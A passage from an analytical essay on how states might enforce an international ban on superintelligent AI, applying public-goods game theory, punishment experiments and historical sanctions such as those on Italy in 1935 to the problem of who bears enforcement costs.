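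Olson and Zeckhauser expect the smaller states to win if a large state threatens to stop contributing until the others pay more. The large state would lose most if it carried out the threat, and even if it won, a small country would add only a little. Signing a treaty weakens the large state's position further, because it can no longer threaten to leave the others unprotected. The time to agree on who pays is therefore before signing, but alliance treaties usually leave this out. The MIRI agreement likewise omits who pays the cost of confronting a violator.

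By this argument, the United States and China would be the main enforcers of an AI ban, but they are also the countries best placed to break it. If one broke the ban, the other would have the most at stake and the greatest capacity to act, but would also bear the heaviest burden. If both broke it, enforcement would fall to middle powers, none of which is the obvious one to act first.

### How contributions add up

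How much free-riding to expect also depends on how states' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed a summation good, where the amount available is the total of what everyone provides, as with the listening posts. For a weakest-link good, it is the smallest amount that anyone provides. If each resident of an island is responsible for one stretch of a sea wall, the wall protects everyone only up to the height of its lowest part. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, people will use the best one, and the others add little.

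Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argue that people can be expected to free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. A sea wall is a weakest-link good, since a resident who leaves a gap in it gets flooded along with everyone else. A vaccine is a best-shot good, since a laboratory that stops looking for one can still use another laboratory's.

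Hirshleifer's distinction fits several enforcement measures reasonably well, although he was not writing about treaties. The analysis below is an inference from how those measures work, not a tested result.

Denying chips to a violator is close to a weakest-link good. If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea refuse to sell but a fourth supplier delivers all the chips the violator wants, the refusals achieve nothing. Each supplier's refusal is decisive as long as the others also refuse, so none can leave the work to the rest. This is the threshold game with k equal to n. Economists call it an assurance problem, because each state will cooperate if it is confident that the others will, but not otherwise. But this requires every supplier to value the ban more than the sales it gives up. The weakest-link comparison is inexact, because a supplier that can deliver only a few old chips does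 limited damage. Countries that make no chips also matter if smugglers can buy and resell them there.

Trade and financial sanctions are closer to summation with a threshold. The losses they cause add up across senders, but the violator may not give in until the losses reach a certain level. Because states differ in size, this threshold is better measured as a share of the violator's trade than as a number of countries. A large trading partner may well decide whether the sanctions reach the threshold, but Uruguay almost never would, so it has little reason to give up its own exports. If fifty countries in Uruguay's position all kept trading, the sanctions could fail.

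Sabotage is nearly a best-shot good. If the most capable state can disable the data centre, a weaker attack by another state adds little and could alert the violator if it comes first. The same goes for finding a secret project, provided that whoever finds it tells the others. These measures need the fewest participants, so they leave the most room for other states to free-ride. A group could therefore find it easier to start a cyberattack than an embargo, but harder to get anyone to share the cost.

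### When governments disagree about the danger

The model has so far assumed that every state knows b, its gain from stopping the violator. With ASI, governments would disagree widely about this gain, which the model can represent by giving them different values of b. A state's b is roughly the loss that ASI would cause it, multiplied by the chance it assigns to that loss and by the chance that enforcement would prevent it.

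Suppose that an ASI disaster would cost each state $1 trillion and that a $20 billion attack would certainly prevent it. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10% values the attack at $100 billion. One that puts it at 1% values the attack at only $10 billion, so it will not pay for the attack even if nobody else will. When every player is in this position, each does best by staying out, whatever the others do. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) call this a "missing hero dilemma" in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*. Ten governments that each put the chance at 1% would together gain $100 billion from the $20 billion attack, but none would carry it out.

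Disagreement about the danger can make sabotage more likely, as long as at least one government able to carry it out takes the danger seriously. If two out of ten governments are worried, the rest are sceptical, and everyone knows which two are worried, neither can expect help from the other eight. The dilemma then has only two players, and the chance that nobody acts is 4%, compared with 17% if all ten were worried. If only one government were worried, it would certainly act.

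Sanctions that need six participants would fail in the same group, because only two states would have any reason to join. Chip denial would fail if one major supplier was sceptical, however worried the other governments were. A government could also have a negative b. If it expected an ally to build ASI safely and share the benefits, it would want the project to succeed, and might sell the ally chips or warn it of an attack. Conversely, a government that thought the risk of extinction was nonsense might still commit substantial resources to stop a rival from getting ahead.

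A government's stated view of the danger is also poor evidence of its b, because admitting to a high b invites others to wait for it to act. Governments may also sincerely underestimate the danger. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that neutralism and pacifism were popular in small countries partly because nothing those countries did could change the balance between the superpowers, while large countries, whose efforts did matter, kept stressing the urgency of the struggle. Governments that could do little about ASI might likewise find it easier to believe there was little to worry about.

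## Which threats of punishment the punishers would carry out

Unlike the players in the volunteer's dilemma, governments deal with each other for decades, so they can answer a violation this year with a penalty next year. If the penalty outweighs what the violator gained, it would have done better to comply. The same method can work on states that refuse to punish. If Brazil has a duty to join an embargo and stays out, the others can penalise Brazil, and then any state that won't help penalise Brazil. Game theorists have proved that such threats can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, as long as the players care enough about the future.

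In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) pointed out that this result leaves it unclear why countries don't always cooperate. He thought the theory behind it ignored that governments can talk. After a violation, the countries due to punish it can meet, see that the punishment would hurt them too, and agree to cancel it. Economists call a threatened punishment renegotiation-proof if the punishers would not prefer to cancel it once it falls due. A threat that fails this test will not deter a government that knows the punishers would prefer to cancel.

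### Why large groups would rather forgive

In the simplest form of Barrett's model, each of n countries either complies with a treaty or does not. Each country that complies loses c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. If z countries comply, each of them gets bz − c and each of the others gets bz. Barrett assumes that c is greater than b, so no country would comply on its own, but less than nb, so all are better off if all comply than if none do. The game repeats indefinitely.

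Suppose ten countries have a treaty, with b = 2 and c = 9. If all comply, each gets 20 − 9 = 11 per period. If one country cheats, it gets 18, because it saves the 9 but loses the 2 it got from its own compliance. Its gain is c − b, or 7.

The harshest response is for everyone to stop complying forever. The cheat would gain 7 once and then lose 11 in every later period. No country could do better by returning to compliance alone, since it would get 2 − 9 = −7 instead of 0. But all ten could get 11 each instead of 0 if they resumed compliance together, so they would presumably agree to do so.

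Barrett therefore considered a milder penalty, called Getting-Even. The violator has to comply for one period while the others stop and benefit from its compliance, and then everyone complies again. With ten countries, this still hurts the punishers too much, because the other nine get only 2 each when the violator alone complies, compared with 11 if they forgive it.

Fewer punishers would do less damage to one another. If m countries stop complying, each of them gets b(n − m) in that period, and forgiving the violator would give each of them bn − c. They will go through with the penalty if

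b(n − m) ≥ bn − c, which simplifies to m ≤ c/b.

When countries punish by ceasing to comply, each punisher saves the cost of complying but loses a benefit, b, for every country that stops. Carrying out the punishment is therefore worthwhile for them only if few countries take part.

The penalty must also be large enough to deter. It costs the violator bm, because m countries have stopped providing it with b. The violator does not suffer this until the next period, to which it gives a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1. The threat works if

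δbm ≥ c − b.

The same condition ensures that the violator accepts its penalty, because refusing to comply during the penalty period would save it another c − b but lead to another penalty afterwards.

With b = 2 and c = 9, m can be at most 4.5, which means four countries, so if all the others have to punish, the treaty can have at most five members. Barrett's formula gives the same limit when, as here, a country benefits equally from others' compliance whether or not it complies itself. A treaty with fewer than five members would not be worth having, because even four would each get 8 − 9 = −1. This treaty therefore works with exactly five members, and each gains only 1.

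That small gain is typical. When all the others punish, the limit on n implies that bn − c is at most b, so each country gains no more from the whole treaty than from one other country's compliance. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation when b is 1 and c is 149, so each gives up 149 to get 150. *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999), the journal version of the paper, concludes more generally that about 200 countries can sustain such a treaty only when the gains from it are small.

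### Four designated punishers

In 2008, Froyn and Hovi proposed getting around this limit by letting only some countries punish. *A Full Participation Agreement On Global Emission Reduction Through Strategic Investments* (Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann, 2010) describes this strategy, called Penance-m. After a violation, m designated countries stop complying for one period while the violator and everyone else comply. If a designated country fails to punish, m countries punish it in the next period.

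The table shows what each country gets during the penalty period in the ten-country example.

| | Violator | Each punisher | Each other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone forgives | 11 | none | 11 |
| Four countries stop complying | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| All nine others stop complying | −7 | 2 | none |

Four punishers get 12 each, more than the 11 they would get by forgiving, so they will not want to cancel the punishment. The violator loses 8, which deters it if 8δ is at least 7, so δ must be at least 0.875. Neither condition depends on the number of countries in the treaty, so four punishers would be enough for a treaty with 10 members or 190. Kratzsch and colleagues give a lower threshold of 1 − b/c, about 0.78 in this example, because their formula allows a fractional number of punishers.

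Second-order free-riding does not arise here, because punishers get a higher payoff than countries in any other role. A designated country that kept complying would get 5 instead of 12, even before the others penalised it. The difficulty is keeping the remaining five countries compliant, which also depends on the threat of a penalty for unauthorised non-compliance.

An earlier proposal, in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006), also reduced the number of punishers. It replaced a global treaty with two regional ones, and each region punished its own violators. Two such treaties can have at least twice as many members in total as one, according to *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016). In the example above, two groups of five could cover all ten countries. Designated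 punishers remove the limit on membership altogether. *Pareto-efficient climate agreements* (Asheim and Holtsmark) found that this result still holds when countries choose how much to cut emissions, if they give the future enough weight.

The result depends on who has to agree before the punishment is cancelled. Fujita and Takashima explain that, under the usual test, a punishment fails only if all the players would gain by going straight back to cooperation. This punishment passes because the four punishers would not gain. In an appendix to the 1998 paper, Barrett had already considered limiting the number of punishers, but he rejected the idea because he required that none of the other countries want to renegotiate. In the example, the five countries that are neither violator nor punisher lose 8 each, as much as the violator does. Together these five lose 40, while the four punishers together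 gain only 4. If the five paid each punisher 2 to forgive the violator, everyone would be better off.

Barrett showed that if countries can make such payments, the old limit applies again. Direct payments to excuse a violator would be unusual in diplomacy, but governments can apply pressure or offer favours on other issues. Designated punishment is therefore more credible than punishment by everyone, but probably less credible than the two inequalities imply. A treaty could make it somewhat more credible by giving only the designated countries the right to call off a penalty.

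A threat is also more likely to deter if violations are caught sooner. Suppose each period lasts a year and a government values next year's benefits at 77% of this year's. A threat that needs a δ of 0.875 will not deter it. If inspectors could catch a violation within six months, and the penalty also lasted six months, the government would value the next period's benefits at the square root of 0.77, or about 0.88, which is just enough. Kratzsch and colleagues suggest that politicians seeking re-election give the future too little weight. They propose that one country invest in technology that makes compliance cheaper for everyone. If c fell from 9 to 4, two punishers would be enough and δ would need to be only 0.5. But they acknowledge that each country would prefer another to make the investment.

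### Why suspending an AI ban is a poor punishment

Barrett's punishers are willing to punish because doing so lets them temporarily suspend their own obligations. In a climate treaty, they burn more coal for a year. Under an AI ban, they would resume the prohibited work, so designating four punishers could lead to four new attempts to build ASI.

A government that thinks ASI would kill its own population gains nothing from such a break. It would refrain from building ASI even without a treaty, which means that its b is greater than its c. Barrett's model excludes such governments, but if we apply the inequality m ≤ c/b to them, c/b is less than one, so the largest number of countries that would carry out the threat is zero. The threat to abandon the ban is therefore least believable when it comes from the governments most committed to the ban.

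Barrett argues that industrial countries gained so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have banned them on its own. Other countries would therefore have had little reason to believe a threat to resume production. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals, instead used trade restrictions against countries that had not joined.

States that fear ASI could still suspend less dangerous parts of an agreement, such as a violator's access to shared computers. Beyond that, they need punishments like embargoes or sabotage, which harm the punisher too without freeing it from any of its own obligations. Suppose four countries in the earlier example impose an embargo that lowers the violator's payoff by 8 and each of their own by 1, while all ten countries keep complying with the ban itself. If the violator has already stopped its project, each punisher gets 10 by going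 ahead with the embargo and 11 by cancelling it. A threat to punish shirkers can keep any one of the four from dropping out, but all four together would rather call the embargo off, so even a small loss to the punishers is enough to fail Barrett's test.

The test may be too strict, because it assumes that forgiving a violator fully restores cooperation. A government that expected more violations after an amnesty might think the embargo worth 1. Barrett would answer that countries can't commit themselves not to renegotiate, and that if they can forgive once, they can forgive again. Governments sometimes protect their reputations by carrying out threats that also hurt themselves, but a treaty that relied on this would depend on something outside its own terms.

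Punishers can more easily justify an embargo or attack while the violator is still working on ASI, because it may prevent a disaster. They then face the one-off choice described in the previous section, rather than a choice between penalising a past offence and returning to full compliance, and may decide that enforcement is worthwhile. Threats to stop a project can therefore be more credible than threats to penalise a government for one it has abandoned. But if a government expects nothing worse than being made to stop, it may lose little by trying to build ASI.

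Barrett's model also assumes that there will always be a next period in which to punish. Most of the climate models that Fujita and Takashima review assume that one period's emissions have no lasting effect on what countries can gain or lose later. Research towards ASI would have lasting effects, because a violator would keep what it had learned and might complete ASI before anyone could punish it. If a government thought it had a 20% chance of doing so, and that it would then be beyond punishment, it would discount the threatened penalty by 20%. Even if it valued next year as highly as this year, it would give the penalty a weight of only 0.8, below the 0.875 that the example requires. The prospect of success would also make cheating more attractive.

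### Whether treaties need much enforcement

Most treaties work without anything like Penance-m. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep the agreements they sign because they negotiated them to suit their interests. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity or the time needed to adjust. They therefore preferred to remedy violations through clarification, technical help and discussion. In their later book *The New Sovereignty*, which Barrett quotes, they added that treaties rarely authorise sanctions and that states rarely use them even when authorised.

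Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was high because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. A treaty that forbade Switzerland to build aircraft carriers would have perfect compliance and no effect. They called cooperation deep when an agreement requires states to depart substantially from what they would otherwise do. Such agreements need more enforcement because a violator has more to gain, and states avoid them because they are unable or unwilling to provide that enforcement.

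Records of compliance alone can't settle the argument, because a treaty with no violations may have required nothing of its members, or its threat of punishment may have been so convincing that nobody tested it. Barrett notes that his theory also predicts a record without violations, since a credible punishment never has to be used. He admits that it is harder to explain why so few treaties mention punishment.

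Barrett thought both sides had neglected states that never join. To separate the two problems, he assumed that every signatory always complies and asked how many countries would sign. With b = 2 and c = 9, five would sign, however many countries there are. If one of the five withdrew, the treaty would no longer be worthwhile for the other four and they would give it up, so the fifth stays. A sixth country would get 12 − 9 = 3 by joining but 10 by staying out. In a world of ten countries, five would sign and get 1 each, and the other five would get 10 each without breaking any promise.

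A habit of keeping promises therefore doesn't solve the problem, because international law doesn't require states to make any. Barrett adds that a treaty that can deter its members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is act as if it had left. This holds when everyone can see what everyone else does. A member's secret ASI project could be more dangerous than a non-member's open one, because the other members might not react until it was too late.

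An AI ban would be deep for some countries and shallow for others. Most governments have no company that could build ASI, so they would be promising not to do something they can't do. The approach of Chayes and Chayes suits them, since they would most likely fail by losing track of chips or misunderstanding a limit on training. The United States and China would be giving up a technology in which their firms have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and that each might hope would give it military superiority. If any treaty needs the enforcement that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had in mind, this one does, unless those two governments come to believe that they would be better off not building ASI even if the other did.

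### Whether fear of ASI could replace enforcement

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments should believe this. They start from two assumptions held by advocates of a US race to ASI: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a race would be extremely dangerous for the states in it. A state might attack a rival to stop it from winning. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home.

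They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance problem, in which each will hold back if it is confident that the other will. In their illustration, each gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (These figures assume that their table lists the column player's payoff first, because otherwise it contradicts their text.) This differs from Barrett's game, in which a country always gains in the short run by cheating.

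Such a treaty could work with imperfect verification. If p is the probability that the other state is complying, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better if p is more than one ninth, so an American government that saw only a 15% chance that China was complying would still do better to comply. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect little need for enforcement and think inspections would mainly establish trust at the start.

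This depends on racing alone being worth much less than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which only punishment can make the parties keep the agreement.

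Whether the value exceeds 10 depends on how likely a government thinks it is to keep control of ASI and how much it wants to dominate. Suppose that losing control is worth 0 and that the government puts the risk of this at 10%. It would then prefer racing alone to mutual restraint if it valued dominance at more than 11.1, slightly above the 10 it gets from peace between equals. At a 50% risk, dominance would have to be worth more than 20. Katzke and Futerman rule out much of this temptation by assuming that states want security and do not seek dominance for its own sake. That may be true of some governments, but Katzke and Futerman themselves quote American advocates of a race who hope to use AI for "robust military superiority".

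The argument also fails if leaders do not believe in the danger. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to need enormous data centres that other countries can see, but they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification harder.

Even in the trust dilemma, a state that cheats faces a penalty, because the other state will start racing too. A government that thinks it could control ASI can make that threat credibly, but the same confidence makes cheating more attractive to it. A government that thinks nobody could control ASI has no reason to cheat or to join a race that another state has started, so it would need some other way to stop the violator.

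Katzke and Futerman write that once leaders understand the danger, the "specter" of conflict "may be enforcement enough". But this conflict would be an attack by one state on another's ASI project, which is itself the most burdensome form of enforcement. For the threat to work, China and the United States would each have to believe that the other's leaders would order such an attack and accept the risk of retaliation.

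## Experiments on who pays to punish

In Barrett's model, countries cancel a punishment whenever forgiving the violator would leave them better off, but people in laboratory experiments often punish anyway. Most of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each member of a small group receives some money and can keep it or put it into a shared project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping their own money.

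Cooperation decays in experiments where participants cannot punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt surveyed 12 such experiments in 1999 and found that participants began by contributing 40–60% of their money on average, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

### Paying to punish free-riders

In 1986, the Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment in which members of four-person groups could pay into a common fund used to fine whoever had contributed least to the group. Cooperation rose, and people who trusted others less paid more into the fund. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups in North America and confirmed the main results. The Americans trusted each other more than the Japanese had and cooperated more when there was no fund, but their payments to the fund did not differ as expected. So it is uncertain whether distrustful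 governments would pay more for enforcement than trusting ones.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let people punish each other individually. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a shared project, and every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one contributed nothing while the others contributed everything, the free-rider earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

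After seeing what the others had given, each player could buy penalty points against them. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Three points were enough to cancel the lone free-rider's extra 12 tokens, so one player could cancel them for 4 tokens, or three players could share the job for 1 token each. Selfish players would have bought no points, because the game ended after a known number of rounds and they gained nothing by punishing. Yet contributions rose greatly when players had the option to punish.

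| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups every round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Punishment used up money, so groups at first earned less with it than without it. Groups that kept the same members earned more with punishment from the fourth round onward, while reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds.

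In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), 84% of participants paid to punish at least once, even though none met the same person twice. Many people evidently do not leave punishment to others even when they have nothing to gain. But the stakes were small. In the 2000 experiment, students earned about $32 on average, and nobody learned who had punished them.

### When the target can strike back

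In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players could retaliate against those who had punished them. *Reciprocity* (Guala, 2012), a review of punishment experiments, reports that players with this option avenged about a quarter of the penalties. Cooperation fell to roughly the level of experiments without punishment, and total earnings were among the lowest in any public goods experiment.

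People who expect retaliation tend to choose milder responses. In an experiment by Dreber and colleagues, which Guala also cites, they preferred to stop cooperating with a cheat rather than pay to harm one. Stopping cooperation is a poor option under an AI ban, so these results are a reason to extend the MIRI draft's ban on reprisals to cover reprisals against sanctions.

Some people also punish those who contribute generously. Fehr and Gächter saw a little of this in Zurich and suggested revenge as one motive, since free-riders might guess that the cooperators had fined them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game in 16 cities. When participants could punish, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens, and they were lower in cities where people punished cooperators more. In a 2011 evolutionary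 model by Rand and Nowak, in which successful strategies spread through a population, punishment did little for cooperation once free-riders could punish too.

Requiring several people to agree on a penalty seems to increase cooperation. Guala cites an experiment by Casari and Luini in which groups cooperated more under such a rule, partly because it reduced revenge and the punishment of cooperators. The MIRI draft lets a single state take Protective Actions without prior approval, which is faster but gives up this safeguard.

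### A fund that also fines those who do not pay

In 2010, Sigmund and colleagues used an evolutionary model to compare two ways of paying for punishment. In peer punishment, people pay after they have seen who cheated. In pool punishment, they pay into a fund in advance, as taxpayers pay for a police force, even if nobody cheats. The model predicted that pool punishment would prevail only if the fund also fined second-order free-riders, who contribute to the shared project but not to the fund. It also predicted that pool punishment would lower average earnings.

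Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, tested who pays to punish in groups of five. In each round, players could stay out for a guaranteed €0.40, or take part and choose whether to put €0.50 into a project that multiplied contributions by 3.1. Before learning what the others had given, they could pay €0.50 for a "police" that took €1 from each participant who gave nothing, for every player who had paid. Afterwards, they could pay €0.50 to fine any such participant €1 themselves. After ten rounds, the experimenters extended both kinds of fine to second-order free-riders.

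From then on, if four members paid for the police, the fifth would save €0.50 by not paying but lose €4 in fines. Eight groups could use both the police and peer punishment. On average, a majority of their members paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. In other groups, which had only the police, few people paid for it until the fines covered second-order free-riders.

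This stability was expensive. If all five players had cooperated without paying for punishment, each would have earned €1.05 a round. The police payment reduced that to €0.55, only €0.15 more than a player got by staying out. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the stable arrangement inefficient to see whether people would choose stability or efficiency, so a treaty fund need not be as wasteful.

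The experimenters also did the hardest part themselves by setting up automatic fines on second-order free-riders. People may not impose such fines on their own. In a comment published with Guala's article, the psychologist Pat Barclay mentions an experiment he ran with Kiyonari in which participants did not punish non-punishers. Under a treaty, some government would have to make Brazil pay. Staying out would also be more attractive than in the experiment, because a country outside an AI ban would still be protected by it, while participants who stayed out gave up any share of the project.

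In very large populations, second-order free-riders usually prevent pool punishment from starting. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods in large populations*, found a possible solution in another evolutionary model. A second fund rewarded people for cooperating and for paying into the punishment fund, and it faded once pool punishment was established. An AI coalition would be far smaller, but it too might need to reward the first states to pay.

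### Whether groups will create a sanctioning body

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), groups of four decided whether to create a sanctioning body. Players first chose whether to take part. Those who did then voted on creating the body, and a single "no" vote prevented it. Once created, the body made its members contribute in full but had no power over anyone else.

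With Fehr and Gächter's payoffs, three players who bound themselves this way would each earn 24 tokens, minus the body's running costs, instead of the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. The outsider would earn 44. Selfish players should accept this, since 24 is more than 20, but participants often voted against a body that left someone free to benefit without contributing. Most of the bodies they created included all four players.

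Governments may well react in the same way. The United States might reject a ban that China had not joined even if it thought the ban would make Americans safer. China's absence could then prevent the coalition from forming, rather than just letting China free-ride on it. The equilibria in which some states enforce the ban and the rest do nothing may therefore be less realistic than the theory suggests.

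### Uncertainty about where catastrophe begins

If players know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid a disaster, fear of the disaster can get them to contribute, as punishment would. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Each member of a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

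Most groups reached 150. A player whose chip was the last one needed would pay €1 to avoid losing €15. But when players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed and groups contributed far too little to be safe. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by just one percentage point. A chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 return), but it was worth €2 to the ten players together. In later experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups cooperated again only when the uncertainty was small.

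A treaty could set a legal limit of 10²⁴ operations, but nobody knows how much computation would produce ASI. If a violator slightly exceeded the limit, each government could reasonably think that its own sanctions would barely change the risk, even if everyone would be better off if they all imposed them. The comparison is imperfect because one violator could cause a disaster whatever the others had done, while in the experiment only the group's total mattered. Still, the experiment suggests that agreement that ASI would be catastrophic may not be enough to make states share the cost of preventing it.

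### Whether people punish like this outside the laboratory

Guala accepts that laboratory subjects pay to punish, but doubts that this is how people sustain cooperation elsewhere. The subjects are usually anonymous and safe from revenge, and often have no milder way to object. Outside the laboratory, people gossip, complain or avoid the offender. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among Bushmen in Botswana. She judged that 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, counting damaged friendships. Only 2% involved physical fights, none of which caused serious injuries.

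Guala adds that successful communities make punishment easy, or even profitable, for those who carry it out. From the thirteenth century until Napoleon's time, villages in Trentino, northern Italy, adopted charters to protect their common pastures. The villages appointed guards, who kept a third of each fine. The guards therefore had no second-order free-riding problem, although somebody first had to set up the system.

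The economist Simon Gächter replied that punishment should be rare where it works. In an experiment he described, groups of three played for 50 rounds. In the second half, average contributions were 17.6 tokens out of 20 with punishment and 6.4 without it. Players used 14.2% of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5.1% in the second. Field records that show few punishments are therefore hard to interpret, because the threat of punishment may be what keeps people cooperating. A treaty with no violations is hard to interpret for the same reason.

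Bowles, Boyd and colleagues agreed with Guala that punishments that place a greater burden on the punishers are usually collective, but gave examples in which the punishers still suffered heavily. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sometimes assigned young men to carry out executions. In two recorded cases, the victim's relatives thought the execution unjustified and killed the young men. Another Australian people, the Walbiri, appointed men to protect punishers from retaliation.

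These cases are closer to treaty enforcement than the laboratory games are, because the punishers were identifiable and the target had allies. They also show that a group can decide on a punishment together but leave a few members to bear the cost. All of this is consistent with Guala's practical advice to keep that cost low or make sure that punishers recover it.

### Applying the results to states

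Some laboratory results are encouraging for states. The leading AI powers are few and will keep dealing with one another, like Fehr and Gächter's groups that stayed together. Government decisions also involve many people, and *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022) found that teams handled sanctions better than individuals. Teams voted more often for fines large enough to deter free-riding. When players could punish each other directly, teams punished low contributors more often and misdirected a smaller share of their punishments.

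But the players in these games usually have equal resources, while the most likely violators of an AI ban are the two most powerful states. Ferguson and Corr, in another reply to Guala, cite evidence that people are less willing to punish a high-status offender. The target's power also affects what punishment costs the punisher. Guala reports that punishment does not significantly increase cooperation unless the target loses at least three times what the punisher pays. An embargo could easily meet that standard against North Korea but might not against the United States.

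In most of the experiments, punishers also know exactly who contributed what. Yoella Bereby-Meyer, another commentator on Guala's article, points to experiments in which one person offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second person refuses. People usually refuse a share they consider unfair, but they accept smaller amounts when they don't know the total, apparently because the offer might be fair. By disputing the evidence, a government accused of secretly training an ASI could exploit the same reluctance to punish when the facts are unclear.

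## Why states stay out of sanctions, and how trade moves to those that do

Some governments will not punish a violator even when nobody disputes the facts. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" American officials were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests under a proposed ban, and Iklé thought they had neglected what would happen after detection. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) that the risk of being caught deters a government from cheating only if that government fears the consequences will outweigh its gains.

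Iklé was pessimistic about those consequences, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. He also thought the injured country might care more about its long-term policies than about answering a violation it could no longer undo. For example, if Washington were negotiating with Moscow about Berlin, it might not want to end the talks over one illegal test.

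Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the Soviet Union tested secretly and the United States responded only by resuming its own tests, the Soviet Union would gain if it wasn't caught and be roughly back where it started if it was, so it would lose little by trying. To deter it, the United States would have to build up its forces enough to leave the Soviet Union worse off than before. Iklé warned that this meant a "double sacrifice", since Americans would have to spend more on defence and also risk a faster arms race. Similarly, a state has little to lose by starting an illegal ASI project if the only threat is that the project will be shut down.

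When a treaty was between two superpowers, it was obvious who would have to respond to a violation. Roberts points out that in treaties with many members, a violation may pose little or no threat to most of them.

### Reasons to refuse

The simplest reason states stay out of sanctions is that joining would lose them trade. In January 1980, the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan and asked other exporters not to fill the gap. Argentina refused because its economy depended on farm exports and the Soviet Union was offering more than the world price. The Soviet Union soon became the main buyer of Argentine grain. President Reagan, who had promised American farmers he would end the embargo, lifted it in April 1981.

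Governments may also stay out because they doubt the evidence. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, the administration's failure to prove this led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence in general. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and again failed to persuade its critics. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join punitive measures. An inspectorate that shared its findings with every member would remove that excuse, but those governments would still be reluctant to take part.

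Other governments expect somebody else to act. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in making North Korea comply, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq. In effect, each region left the other's violator to the United States. Governments rarely admit to waiting for others, so it is hard to tell whether these members were free-riding or didn't care. The difference matters for treaty design because a free-rider might join if its participation were decisive, but an indifferent government would not.

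The other common reasons are alliance with the target, fear of reprisal and the protection of domestic industries. All three weakened the sanctions that the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, imposed on Italy in 1935.

### The League's sanctions on Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. Within about a week, League members had found that Italy had gone to war in violation of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. Under Article 16, members were supposed to cut off trade and finance with such a state. Each government decided for itself how to do this, so the Assembly set up a committee to coordinate them. The committee's five proposals appear in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936).

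| Proposal | Adopted (1935) | What governments were asked to do |
|---|---|---|
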